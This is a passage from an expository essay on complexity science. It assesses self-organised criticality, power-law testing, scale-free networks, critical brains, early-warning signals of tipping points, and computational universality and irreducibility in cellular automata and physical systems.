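| The centre topples | 1 4 2 | 3 0 4 | 0 3 1 |
| The top-middle and middle-right sites topple | 2 0 4 | 3 2 0 | 0 3 2 |
| The top-right corner topples | 2 1 0 | 3 2 1 | 0 3 2 |

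One grain caused four topplings and sent four grains over the edge. On the bottom-left corner it would have caused none.

Avalanches on an empty grid are small and few grains reach the edge, so the pile grows, while avalanches on an overloaded grid are huge and shrink the pile. The pile settles where, on average, one grain leaves for each one added. Since topplings push grains in all directions, a grain moves at random, and the number of steps it takes to leave is proportional to the square of the grid's width. Avalanches on a grid ten times wider are therefore about a hundred times larger on average, and their only typical size is the one set by the grid.

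Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld found that the number of avalanches of size s on a 50 by 50 grid fell roughly as s^(−0.98) over a hundredfold range of sizes. They did not tune any parameters to get this result. Changing the toppling threshold only relabels the sites, so the critical point is an attractor. In a longer paper, *Self-organized criticality* (1988), they listed the light of quasars, sunspots, the flow of the Nile and stock prices among the phenomena this mechanism might explain.

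Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015), in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, separate four claims that people have made about self-organized criticality. The most modest is that some systems in nature tune themselves to a phase transition. The next two, that self-tuning causes all natural fractals and all power laws, have long been known to be wrong. The boldest is that self-tuning explains why history is full of unpredictable upheavals. Only the first has firm support, and in 2015 that support came mainly from computer models.

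### Sand, rice and rain

The model predicts power laws for avalanches, but experiments around 1990 failed to find robust ones in real sandpiles. In 1996 Frette, Christensen, Malthe-Sørenssen and others reported on piles of two kinds of rice. The avalanches of long grains had the predicted statistics, but those of rounder grains did not. The researchers concluded that self-organised criticality is less universal than its inventors had supposed, because it depends on how the grains lose energy.

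*Stretched exponentials and power laws in granular avalanching* offers inertia as a reason. Single grains rolling down a slope build up speed, and their inertia carries them past places where they could have stopped. Grains that move in clusters lose their speed at once, as grains in the model do. Inertia therefore still matters after coarse-graining, and nobody could have known this from the model alone.

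According to Watkins and colleagues, researchers never established how the avalanches in the original sandpile model scale. The model's inventors wanted to explain "1/f noise", a kind of slow fluctuation found in many electrical and natural signals, but later analysis showed that it produces 1/f² noise instead. The Manna model and the Oslo model, which is based on the rice experiments, are much better examples of universality. They share one set of exponents, and changing the grid or other details of the Manna model does not change its exponents. So self-tuned systems can form a universality class, at least in computer simulations.

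The models also have to be driven slowly enough for each avalanche to finish before the next begins, and some physicists regard this requirement as a form of tuning. Watkins and colleagues list thresholds, avalanches and slow driving as likely sufficient conditions, but add that the list may be incomplete. A well-known model of forest fires seems to meet these conditions and still lacks proper scaling.

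Peters and Neelin found in 2006 that rainfall increases abruptly once the water vapour in the air passes a certain value, much as an order parameter does at a phase transition. The atmosphere spends a lot of its time near that value, but vapour can build up beyond it and a downpour can take it well below. Natural systems may more often hover around a transition in this way than settle on it. This claim is weaker than Bak's and probably more realistic.

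Bak argued that if the Earth's crust is in the same kind of state as a sandpile, predicting the course of a single earthquake is hopeless. In a sandpile, the moments before a large avalanche look just like those before a small one, because an avalanche's final size depends on small details far away. Statistical prediction is still possible. Large earthquakes cluster in time, and a region that has been quiet for thousands of years is relatively safe, contrary to the popular belief that it is overdue.

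### What a straight line proves

A power law p(x) ∝ x^(−α) is a straight line on logarithmic axes, since log p = −α log x + constant. For decades researchers plotted their data this way and reported a power law when they saw a line. Holme (2018) jokes in *me and power laws* that power laws would be abundant if a line only had to look straight when you squint at the screen from the side.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed that a roughly straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence of a power law. They drew samples of 100 numbers from a power law, a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithms follow a bell curve) and an exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight. Even when the data do follow a power law, fitting a line to the plot can give the wrong exponent. In a test with 10,000 numbers and a true exponent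 of 2.5, a line fitted to the histogram gave about 1.4, while maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method, gave 2.50.

The difference matters to anyone who extrapolates, for example to estimate the odds of the largest disasters. Take their power law with α = 2.5 and their log-normal, both starting at 15. The two distributions differ by less than a factor of three in the chance of a value more than ten, a hundred or a thousand times that minimum. At a million times the minimum, the log-normal gives a chance roughly 460,000 times smaller. With 100 observations or fewer, their test could not rule out the power law even when the numbers came from the log-normal, but with larger samples it could.

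Their remedy has three steps. The first is to estimate the exponent and the value above which the power law is supposed to hold. The second is to generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law and count how many deviate from their own best fit by more than the real data do. If fewer than one in ten do, the power law is rejected. The third is to compare the power law with rival curves.

"Power-law distributions in empirical data" tested 24 data sets that people had claimed followed power laws. Seven did not, including earthquakes, forest fires, personal wealth and links to websites. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but the evidence was convincing only for the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. The tests ruled out a log-normal distribution for only one of the 24 data sets.

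This is less damaging to self-organised criticality than it looks. A finite pile cannot have an avalanche larger than itself, so the theory predicts a power law that cuts off at the largest sizes. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with such a cut-off fitted the data on earthquakes, fires and solar flares clearly better than a pure one. For flares, Watkins and colleagues report that the power law spans more than eight orders of magnitude in energy, far more than the one or two typical of reported fractals.

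But a real power law does not prove criticality either. Suppose many things grow exponentially at a rate g and each stops at a random moment, with a chance λ per unit of time. The share still growing after time t is e^(−λt), and by then their size is e^(gt), so the share that ends up larger than x is

x^(−λ/g)

If growing companies doubled in size every year and half of them stopped growing each year, one in a thousand would end up more than a thousand times its starting size, even if the companies never interacted. To show that a system is critical, researchers also need evidence that distant parts influence one another, which is much harder to measure.

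### Are networks scale-free?

Researchers had the same argument about networks. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that the number of links per node, called its degree, follows a power law in several very different networks. They called such networks scale-free and proposed that they form by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Many researchers saw this as the leading example of a law that covers cells, societies and the internet.

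Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 network data sets for scale-free structure, in which the number of links per node follows a power law. They classed the networks by strength of evidence. Only 4 per cent reached the strongest class, where the power law has to be plausible, have an exponent between 2 and 3, and fit no worse than the alternative distributions in nearly every version of the network. No direct or indirect evidence of scale-free structure was found in 49 per cent. A log-normal fitted at least as well as a power law in 88 per cent of cases. Social networks were weakly scale-free at best, while a few biological and technological networks showed strong evidence of scale-free structure.

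The percentages depend on which networks are in the collection. In the 2018 preprint, Broido and Clauset list more than half of the data sets as biological. Many of the biological networks that fail are maps of fungi, which grow through space and were never good candidates for the law. The variety among the networks is stronger evidence against a universal law than any single percentage.

Barabási, in *Love is all you need*, raised two objections to the preprint. The first is that the theory does not predict a pure power law for real networks. They lose nodes, add links between old nodes and contain nodes of unequal appeal, and each of these changes the curve in a predictable way. He compared fitting a pure power law to all of them to dropping a feather from a window and concluding that Newton was wrong about gravity. The second objection is that the test misclassifies networks whose type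 is known. Of the artificial networks grown by preferential attachment, 38 per cent did not qualify as even weakly scale-free and none reached the strongest class, while about half of the purely random networks passed as weakly scale-free.

The second objection is serious, and it makes the 4 per cent figure hard to interpret. But the test does pick up a difference between preferential-attachment networks and real ones. According to the preprint, 60 per cent of the preferential-attachment networks reached the second-highest class, compared with 10 per cent of the real networks in the published version. The first objection has a drawback too. If every deviation from a power law counts as a correction, the theory no longer offers a simple law, and nobody can test it without first building a separate model for each network.

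In *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018), Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues tried to make the looser idea exact by allowing the power law to be multiplied by any function that changes slowly enough at high degrees, such as a logarithm. By this definition, 49 per cent of the undirected networks they examined have power-law degrees. But the definition restricts the curve only as degrees go to infinity, so below any finite degree it can have any shape. Voitalov and colleagues accept that no statistical test on finite data can therefore show whether a network meets the definition. Instead, they apply several estimators and see whether the results agree. *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence* (2020) raises a similar difficulty about the original test, since nobody knows how much data it needs to be accurate.

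Researchers can also compare networks of several sizes, as physicists do with percolation grids. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) does this by picking nodes at random from each real network to make smaller ones, and finds that many networks pass. This is better evidence than a single fit, though the smaller networks are not independent cases because they are samples of the same data.

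Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thinks the two camps mean different things by "scale-free". One means a statistical property of the finite network in the data, and the other means what the network would become if it grew forever. Extrapolating to infinity requires knowing how the network grows, which nobody has recorded for many networks. *Six Decades Post-Discovery of Taylor's Power Law* (2025) still concludes that scale-free methods can hardly be precise for finite networks.

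For most predictions, the exact curve matters less than whether a few nodes have very many links. In a standard approximation, a disease can persist in a network if its infection rate per link, divided by its recovery rate, exceeds ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, the average degree divided by the average squared degree. If everybody has 4 contacts, this threshold is 0.25. If 99 per cent of people have 3 contacts and 1 per cent have 103, the average is still 4, but the threshold falls to about 0.035, even though the network has only two kinds of people and no power law. A useful generalisation is therefore that highly unequal degrees have these effects whether or not they follow a pure power law, and Barabási makes much the same point.

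### The edge of chaos

A related claim is that systems behave in the most interesting ways on the border between order and chaos. The physicist Vicsek wrote in 2002 that this seems to be a general property of systems capable of complex behaviour. The original evidence came from cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update by the same table. The table gives a cell's next state for every possible combination of its own state and its neighbours' states.

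Christopher Langton described the rule tables of cellular automata by a number λ, which for cells with two states is the share of entries that make the cell live. If λ is 0, every cell is dead after one step. With random tables, raising λ towards ½ usually changes the behaviour from frozen patterns to repeating ones and then to disorder. Near the transition to disorder, some patterns last a long time and travel. Langton argued in 1990 that computation should be easiest near this transition, because it needs lasting patterns to store information and moving ones to transmit it.

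In 1988, Norman Packard used a genetic algorithm, which copies the best rules with random changes over many generations, to evolve automata for a simple task. Each automaton started with a row of 0s and 1s and had to turn every cell to 1 if most cells were 1 at the start, and to 0 otherwise. Packard reported that the successful rules clustered near the values of λ where chaos sets in. If this held in general, evolution would drive systems to the edge of chaos.

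When Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield repeated the experiment in 1993, their best rules clustered close to λ = ½, well away from Packard's values. They argued that this should happen because the task is symmetric. Swapping all the 0s and 1s in the starting row should swap the answer. A rule that respects this symmetry must give opposite outputs for opposite neighbourhoods, so exactly half of its entries are 1. They suspected that Packard's result came from some detail of the genetic algorithm.

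Part of the problem is that λ gives some information about random tables on average but little about a particular one. In the simplest automata, a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two nearest neighbours, so the table has eight entries. The rule that leaves every cell unchanged has four live entries, and so does Rule 30, which produces patterns that look random. Both rules therefore have λ = ½.

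Mitchell and colleagues repeated the experiment that had been the main experimental support for the idea that selection leads systems to phase transitions, and they could not reproduce its result. Their finding was limited to one task and one measure, and they did not claim to have shown that computation is unrelated to phase transitions. But a claim about all adaptive systems had rested largely on the original experiment.

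### The critical brain

The brain is the most actively studied candidate for self-tuned criticality. The branching ratio, m, is the average number of further neurons that one active neuron sets off. If m is below 1, a single spike leads on average to 1/(1 − m) spikes in total, counting itself, which is 10 spikes for m = 0.9 and 50 for m = 0.98. Above 1, activity can grow until something stops it, as in a seizure. At the critical point, where m is exactly 1, avalanches of all sizes occur, and in theory their number falls with size s as s^(−3/2).

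John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz found this exponent in 2003. They recorded activity in slices of rat cortex with grids of about 60 electrodes and counted how many electrodes detected each burst. The branching ratio was close to 1. Models suggest that a brain might benefit from this because a network near its critical point can respond to both very weak and very strong signals.

Sixty electrodes cover less than two decades, so the earlier points about straight lines apply here too. A more interesting objection is that power-law avalanches can have another cause. In 2017, Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed that unconnected model neurons can produce them if they all receive the same fluctuating input. These avalanches even satisfied a relation between the exponents for size and duration that many researchers had treated as a stricter test of criticality. Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann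 corrected for the fact that electrodes record only a tiny fraction of neurons, and estimated a branching ratio of about 0.98 in living animals, slightly below the critical value of 1. Brain scans suggest something similar, as Watkins and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which resting activity moved around near a percolation transition, much as the atmosphere does near the onset of rain.

Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew defended the hypothesis in 2025 with an analysis of 140 data sets published since 2003. They argue that criticality is a set point to which healthy brains return, and that a choice of method explains much of the old disagreement. Probably the best evidence for a set point is an experiment in which Hengen's laboratory closed one eye of young rats. Activity in the visual cortex moved away from criticality and came back within about two days, although the eye stayed shut.

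A system's return to near criticality after a disturbance is much more convincing evidence than another measured exponent. Touboul and Destexhe's objection still has some force, because closing an eye also changes the input that the neurons share. But shared input would have to recover on the same schedule to explain the return. The evidence seems to suggest that brains operate near criticality and are regulated to stay there. Evolution may have tuned brains this way for good reasons, and the finding doesn't support the idea that sandpiles and economies do the same.

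### Warnings of sudden change

Even if complex systems do not all sit at critical points, they might still give the same warning before they change abruptly. This idea has a sound mathematical basis. Many systems recover from small disturbances more and more slowly as they approach a point where their steady state becomes unstable, which is called critical slowing down. In the logistic map, for example, the steady population becomes unstable at r = 3. A small deviation from it shrinks by a fifth each year at r = 2.8, but by only 2 per cent at r = 2.98.

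Random shocks make it visible. Suppose that a share a of each deviation is left after one step, and that a new shock of variance σ² then arrives. The deviations settle to a variance of

σ² / (1 − a²)

and the correlation between one step and the next is a. As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance goes up fourfold, from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ². An observer who sees both the variance and the correlation rise can suspect that the system is losing stability, without having any model of it. Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed in 2009 that such signals could warn of change in ecosystems, markets and the climate.

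Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested for warning signals of change in a whole lake. Over several years they gradually added largemouth bass to a lake dominated by small fish, and compared it with an untouched lake nearby. The food web eventually switched to one dominated by bass. Warning signals appeared in the algae more than a year before the switch was complete. The test succeeded, but the experimenters knew which lake was changing and had daily measurements and a control.

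During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed by around ten degrees within decades, apparently without early warning signs. In 2010, Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen looked in ice cores for rising variance and correlation before these jumps and found neither. They concluded that random disturbances had pushed the climate from one state to another while both were still stable. Critical slowing down gives no warning of that kind of jump. Later studies did report signals in particular frequency ranges, so the question is still open.

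False alarms are possible too. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that were not losing stability and found that those that crashed by chance had often shown the supposed warning signs beforehand. Anyone who tests the method only on historical collapses will therefore overrate it.

The most publicised use of the method concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north and returns cold water at depth. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated in 2023 that it would collapse around 2057, with a 95 per cent range from 2025 to 2095. Continuous direct measurements go back only to 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a proxy. They fitted a simple model in which a control parameter has been moving steadily towards a tipping point, and extrapolated to the date when it would reach that point.

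Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the calculation in 2024 with other temperature records and other indirect measures of the circulation. The estimated dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. Old temperature records have many gaps, and the way researchers fill them can itself change the variance. In 2025, Jonathan Baker and colleagues subjected 34 climate models to extreme greenhouse warming or floods of fresh water. The circulation weakened in all of them but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up.

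Climate models may be too stable, so Baker's result does not rule out a collapse. Rising variance can suggest that a system is becoming less stable, and that might justify caution. But predicting when a collapse will happen requires knowing how the control parameter will change and where the tipping point is. These depend on oceanography, which Baker's result shows the general method leaves out.

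### Has the field overpromised?

In *A misunderstanding of complexity*, the mathematician John D. Cook argues that a particular complex system does not necessarily come from a simple rule just because simple rules can produce complex behaviour. Many of these claims rely on that inference, but examples such as fractals and cellular automata show only that this can happen, not how often it does. Cook is also sceptical of the milder idea that one complex system can serve as a quantitative model of another, for example, that the Mandelbrot set could be used to pick stocks.

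The logic of this argument is plainly right, but it doesn't apply to cases where someone has checked that the systems match. Physicists use the Ising model for carbon dioxide because the critical exponents agree, not because both are complex. Researchers studying self-organised criticality often skipped that check and took any power law as evidence for the theory meant to explain it.

In *The Chaoplexity Delusion*, the science journalist John Horgan (2024) groups chaos and complexity research together as "chaoplexity". He says that its researchers promised common laws for brains, economies and immune systems but have found no new fundamental laws of nature. He places it in a line of would-be unifying theories, including cybernetics and catastrophe theory, each of which turned out to be a tool that works well in some contexts.

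The record supports Horgan's doubts about a unified theory of complex systems. But faulting the field for finding "no fundamental laws" is harsh, since most good science finds none. Feigenbaum's constant and the critical exponents are real laws with a limited range, as one should expect if Goldenfeld and Kadanoff are right that complexity has no general laws. Horgan also cites Philip Anderson as a sceptic about a unified theory. Yet Watkins and colleagues quote a later essay in which Anderson praises self-organised criticality as an example of the generalisations that will mark the next stage of physics, while denying that it is the unique solution to the problems it addresses. Anderson apparently saw no conflict between valuing such ideas and doubting that any of them explains everything.

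Plasma physicists who use self-organised criticality defend it roughly on the grounds that it gave them a reason to collect the statistics of solar flares and auroras together. Those observations remain valid even if the theory is wrong. Vicsek concedes that complexity has no unified theory and that an Institute for Complex Systems could almost call itself an Institute for Almost Everything. Vicsek still defends the field, arguing that each level of organisation needs its own laws and that computer models of many interacting units help people find them.

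David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, the best-known centre for this research, defines the subject more narrowly. In an interview quoted in the forum post *On Complexity Science*, he says that complexity science studies systems whose parts have ideas of their own, so "We have to theorize about theorizers." Traders, unlike grains of sand, make forecasts that change the market they are forecasting. On this definition, economics, evolution and neuroscience belong together because they all involve things that adapt, and it hardly matters that power laws are not universal.

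One commenter on the post replies that thinking parts are neither necessary nor sufficient to make a system hard to predict. Eddies in a fluid are hard to predict and involve no thought, whereas anyone can predict that an employee will quit if the salary stops. Krakauer could answer that the definition is about which new concepts a science needs, not how hard its predictions are. But the definition leaves out sandpiles, fluids and magnets, where the field found its most exact results. Under this definition, researchers who study adaptive systems would share a subject and some methods, such as network analysis and simulations of many interacting agents, but so far no law as precise as the ones for magnets.

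## Systems that can compute: when there is no shortcut to the outcome

The edge of chaos is doubtful as a general principle, but Langton's starting point, that very simple automata can compute, has been proved. Given enough space and time, some of them can run any program that an ordinary computer can. Unlike chaos, this limits prediction even for a forecaster who knows the rule and the starting state exactly.

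### Rule 110 and the Game of Life

The simplest cellular automata, whose tables have eight entries, are called elementary. Each entry is 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables, which Wolfram numbered. This is the one for Rule 110:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

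The name comes from the bottom line, since 01101110 is binary for 110. The rule turns a 0 into a 1 if its right neighbour is 1, turns a 1 into a 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and leaves every other cell the same. A single 1 at the end of a stretch of 0s, 00001, becomes 00011, 00111, 01101 and 11111 in successive steps. Long rows usually develop a background that repeats every 14 cells, and small irregularities travel across it at various speeds and collide.

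In Conway's Game of Life, a cell is born if it has three live neighbours and survives if it has two or three. The glider, a pattern of five live cells, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

### Computers made of gliders

A glider can carry one bit of information. Its presence at an agreed time and place stands for 1, and its absence stands for 0. In 1970 Bill Gosper found a "gun", a pattern that sends out a new glider every 30 steps. Two gliders that meet at right angles with the right timing destroy each other completely.

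Colliding streams of gliders are enough to build logic gates. When the stream from a gun crosses an input stream A, a glider from the gun gets through only if no input glider is there to destroy it, so the output is NOT A. When this output crosses a second input stream B, a glider from B gets through only if no NOT A glider is in the way, which means that A was 1. The new output is therefore A AND B.

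NOT and AND gates are enough to build any logic circuit. A computer also needs memory, and Conway's design stored each number as the distance between a small block of cells and the rest of the machine. Gliders could push the block outwards or pull it back, and the memory was unlimited because the block could be any distance away.

The Turing machine is the standard way to make "any program" precise. It has a head that moves along a tape, one cell at a time, and a finite table that determines what the head writes and where it goes next. As far as anyone knows, Turing machines can carry out every calculation that any computer can. A system is universal if it can imitate every Turing machine.

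Rule 110 is universal too, but this was much harder to prove, because its particles move along a line and cannot go around one another. Matthew Cook found the proof in the 1990s while working for Wolfram and published it in 2004. It relies on a very simple computer that deletes the first digit of a string at each step. If that digit was 1, the computer also copies the next entry from a fixed, endlessly repeated list to the end of the string. If it was 0, the computer skips the entry. With the list 01, 1, for example, the string 10 turns into 001, then 01, then 1. In the automaton, stationary particles hold the string and particles arriving from the right carry the list. The row must contain a repeating pattern that continues forever on both sides, or the list would run out.

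### Why no method works for every pattern

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, D loops forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. Given its own text, D therefore stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

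The same limit applies to the Game of Life. A designer can build a pattern that runs a given program and sends a glider through a certain cell only when the program stops. A method for determining, for every pattern, whether a given cell will ever come alive would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Most questions about what a universal automaton will eventually do are likewise undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case.

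This limit is weaker than it may sound. The state after a million steps is always computable, and many particular patterns are easy to settle, such as a lone glider, which travels forever. But no single method settles every pattern. Undecidability also needs unlimited space. A Life grid of 10 by 10 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, so it must eventually repeat a state and then cycle. Its long-run behaviour is therefore decidable in principle, though 10³⁰ steps is far too many to check one by one.

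### From automata to physics

Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that a single moving particle can have undecidable motion. The trick is to store a whole tape in two numbers. Let the binary digits of y be the tape from the head rightwards, and the digits of x the tape from the head leftwards. If d is the first digit of y, moving the head one cell to the right gives

y' = 2y − d and x' = (x + d) / 2

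If x = 0.5 and y = 0.625 (0.10 and 0.101 in binary), the new values are 0.75 and 0.25 (0.110 and 0.01). The digit 1 has moved from the front of y to the front of x. Writing a symbol changes one digit. A map that stretches a square in one direction and squeezes it in the other can therefore act as a Turing machine, and Moore argued that a particle in a suitably shaped three-dimensional landscape can follow such a map. Whether the particle ever enters a certain region is then undecidable, even if we know its starting position exactly.

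The idealisation is that the particle's position is infinitely precise. Each extra cell of tape takes one more binary digit, so a machine that uses 200 cells would need the position to within about 10⁻⁶⁰ of the width of the square, which is more exact than any real particle's position. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas proved in 2012 that even a little random noise makes the long-run statistics of such systems computable. So although noise makes the trajectories of a chaotic system harder to predict, it can remove this obstacle to predicting their statistics. Noise doesn't always prevent computation, however. Peter Gács constructed infinite automata that keep computing reliably when their cells make random errors.

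In "More really is different", Gu, Weedbrook, Perales and Nielsen (2009) applied the argument to magnets, using the Ising model. They chose the interactions between spins on a flat grid so that the lowest-energy arrangement records an automaton's history, with each line following from the one before. Any mistake in the record would raise the energy. The magnetisation at absolute zero then depends on what the automaton does in the long run, so no general method can derive it from the interactions. The result strengthens Anderson's case, echoed in the paper's title, that knowing the laws of the parts is not enough. But it concerns an infinite grid at absolute zero with specially designed interactions. For a finite grid, a computer could in principle try every arrangement.

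Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved a similar result about the spectral gap of a quantum material, which is the difference between its lowest energy and the next one up. If the gap is zero, the material can absorb arbitrarily small amounts of energy, which affects how it conducts and whether it is near a phase transition. They built interactions between neighbouring particles on a flat grid whose lowest-energy state encodes the run of a universal Turing machine, so that whether there is a gap depends on whether the machine stops. No algorithm can therefore determine in every case, from a description of the interactions, whether there is a gap.

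Here too the grid has to be infinite, and each particle needs far more possible states than a spin in a simple magnet has. The result still matters for finite samples, because physicists often calculate the gap for small grids and extrapolate. In these models, the gap can look the same on every grid up to some enormous size and then change, and no general formula gives that size. The percolation threshold is also blurred on small grids, but the blur shrinks at a known rate as the grid grows.

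### Fluids that compute

Terence Tao suggested building a computer out of fluid to attack the problem of whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. The computer would build a smaller, faster copy of itself, which would do the same, and so on. *Universality in computable dynamical systems* (2025) surveys the work that followed. Much of it concerns steady flows, where the velocity at each place never changes and the path of a drifting particle carries out the computation. According to *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), researchers first found such flows for fluids without viscosity in certain curved spaces, by turning them into maps equivalent to a Turing machine. They later found some in ordinary flat space, though the flat version needs infinite energy.

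In *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed that a viscous fluid can compute, although viscosity damps motion and had looked like an obstacle. They chose flows in which the viscous term is exactly zero. A speck carried by the fluid crosses a small disc inside it again and again, and the map from one crossing to the next imitates a universal machine. The machine stops with a given output exactly if the speck enters a given region, so no algorithm can predict in every case whether the speck will enter it. Nobody could set up such a flow in a tank of water. The construction works only in certain closed three-dimensional spaces, and only after a change in how distances are measured there, which is generally not small. It also requires the speck's exact starting point.

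In September 2026 an AI system settled the problem that had motivated Tao. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a computer-checked version, that a flow obeying the equations can develop a singularity in finite time. This does not settle whether water in an ordinary container can do universal computation, because a singularity does not by itself make a flow a computer.

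### Computational irreducibility

Undecidability applies to questions about whether something will ever happen. People who forecast real systems usually want to know what will happen by some date, and a computer can always find that out by running the system's rule. Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility concerns whether there is a faster way. A process is computationally irreducible if finding its state after t steps takes about as much work as running it for t steps.

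Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that this definition is somewhat loose, because it is not always clear how to compare the work done by different machines. Small speed-ups are also always possible. One can treat ten neighbouring cells as a single unit and make a table of what each unit does in ten steps, given the units on either side. The table has 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, but each look-up then covers ten steps. "Substantially less work" must therefore mean a saving of more than a fixed factor.

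Mathematicians have proved part of the idea that some systems have no shortcut to their outcome. Turing's argument also works when the number of steps is limited. Suppose a general method could find what any program will have done after t steps, and needed far fewer than t steps to do so. A programmer could then write a program that uses the method to predict its own behaviour and does the opposite before step t, so the method would be wrong. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a similar theorem in 1965. So there are programs whose results no method can find much faster than by running something like them, and a universal automaton can run those programs.

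Wolfram's broader claims about irreducibility are conjectures. Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by how they behave from typical starts: those that settle into a uniform state (class 1), form repeating or nested patterns (class 2), look random (class 3), or produce moving structures that interact in complicated ways (class 4). Based on computer experiments, Wolfram hypothesised that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible. Wolfram also argued that irreducible processes are abundant in nature and that this explains why physicists have had so much trouble with complex systems. The deadline theorem doesn't establish either claim, because it doesn't apply to automata that nobody has shown to be universal, and it doesn't establish how a universal one behaves from a typical start. Rule 110 is universal, but it is easy to predict from some starts, such as a row of 0s, which produces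 only more 0s.

### A shortcut through Rule 90

From a random start, Rule 90 looks as disordered as many class 3 automata. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. Its new value is therefore the sum of its neighbours' values, where 1 + 1 counts as 0.

If L stands for looking one cell to the left and R for one cell to the right, one step is L + R. Two steps are (L + R)² = L² + 2LR + R². The middle term vanishes because anything added to itself gives 0, which leaves L² + R². Squaring again gives L⁴ + R⁴, and so on. After 2ᵏ steps, each cell is the sum of the starting values of the two cells 2ᵏ places to its left and right.

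Take nine cells and follow the middle one for four steps:

| Step | Cells that the starting row determines |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 |

Calculating the result step by step takes 16 updates. The shortcut only adds the first and last cells of the starting row, 1 and 0, to get 1. For 1,024 steps, the step-by-step method takes about a million updates, while the shortcut still takes one addition. If the number of steps isn't a power of two, the shortcut takes a few jumps. For example, 1,000 steps take six jumps, because 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, and the answer depends on at most 64 starting cells.

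Rule 90 looks disordered but has a shortcut, so a disordered appearance is poor evidence of irreducibility. Rule 110 has no comparably fast shortcut that works from every starting row. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that Rule 110 can imitate Turing machines with only a modest slowdown. A shortcut that fast for Rule 110 would therefore also speed up every program, which the deadline theorem rules out.

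The Game of Life is also universal, yet programs can often skip far ahead in it. Influences travel at most one cell per step, so an 8 by 8 square determines its central 4 by 4 square two steps later. Gosper's Hashlife algorithm stores that result and reuses it wherever the same 8 by 8 square recurs. It combines stored results to advance 16 by 16 squares by four steps, 32 by 32 squares by eight, and so on. For a very repetitive pattern, each doubling of the leap takes little extra computation, and the program can reach step one trillion quickly. In a disordered pattern few squares recur, and Hashlife can be slower than ordinary simulation.

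### Coarse-graining the 256 rules

A forecaster may not need to track every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarser descriptions of all 256 elementary automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and gave each block a single value. They then looked for a new automaton in which each step matches N steps of the old one. Carroll and Parola give the same condition for a good coarse-grained theory, but Israeli and Goldenfeld required it to hold exactly.

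Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. The 16 exceptions are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right swapped, 0 and 1 swapped, or both. They suspect that they lacked the computing power to find a coarse-graining for these 16, and argue that almost every automaton has one at a large enough scale.

In Rule 146, for example, solid stretches of 1s shrink predictably even though the smaller patterns around them look random. A cell becomes 1 only if it and its neighbours are 111, 100 or 001, so three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row. Solid stretches therefore lose a cell at each end every step, and no new stretch of three or more ever forms. If a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all its cells are 1, the blocks exactly follow Rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are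 also 1.

Rule 184 gives a more useful result. It is a crude model of traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is free. Each block of two cells is reduced to one of three values, depending on whether it holds no cars, one or two. The resulting coarse automaton shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams without tracking each car.

Many of the descriptions behind the count of 240 predict very little. Rule 110 was the only elementary automaton that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and the only simple description they found for it is Rule 0, in which every cell is 0 after one step. It works because Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010. If a block of five cells counts as 1 when it reads 01010 and as 0 otherwise, every block is 0 from the first step on. The forecast is correct forever, but it predicts only the absence of one pattern. Song and Grochow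 (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, explain that every reduction to Rule 0 predicts only this kind of absence.

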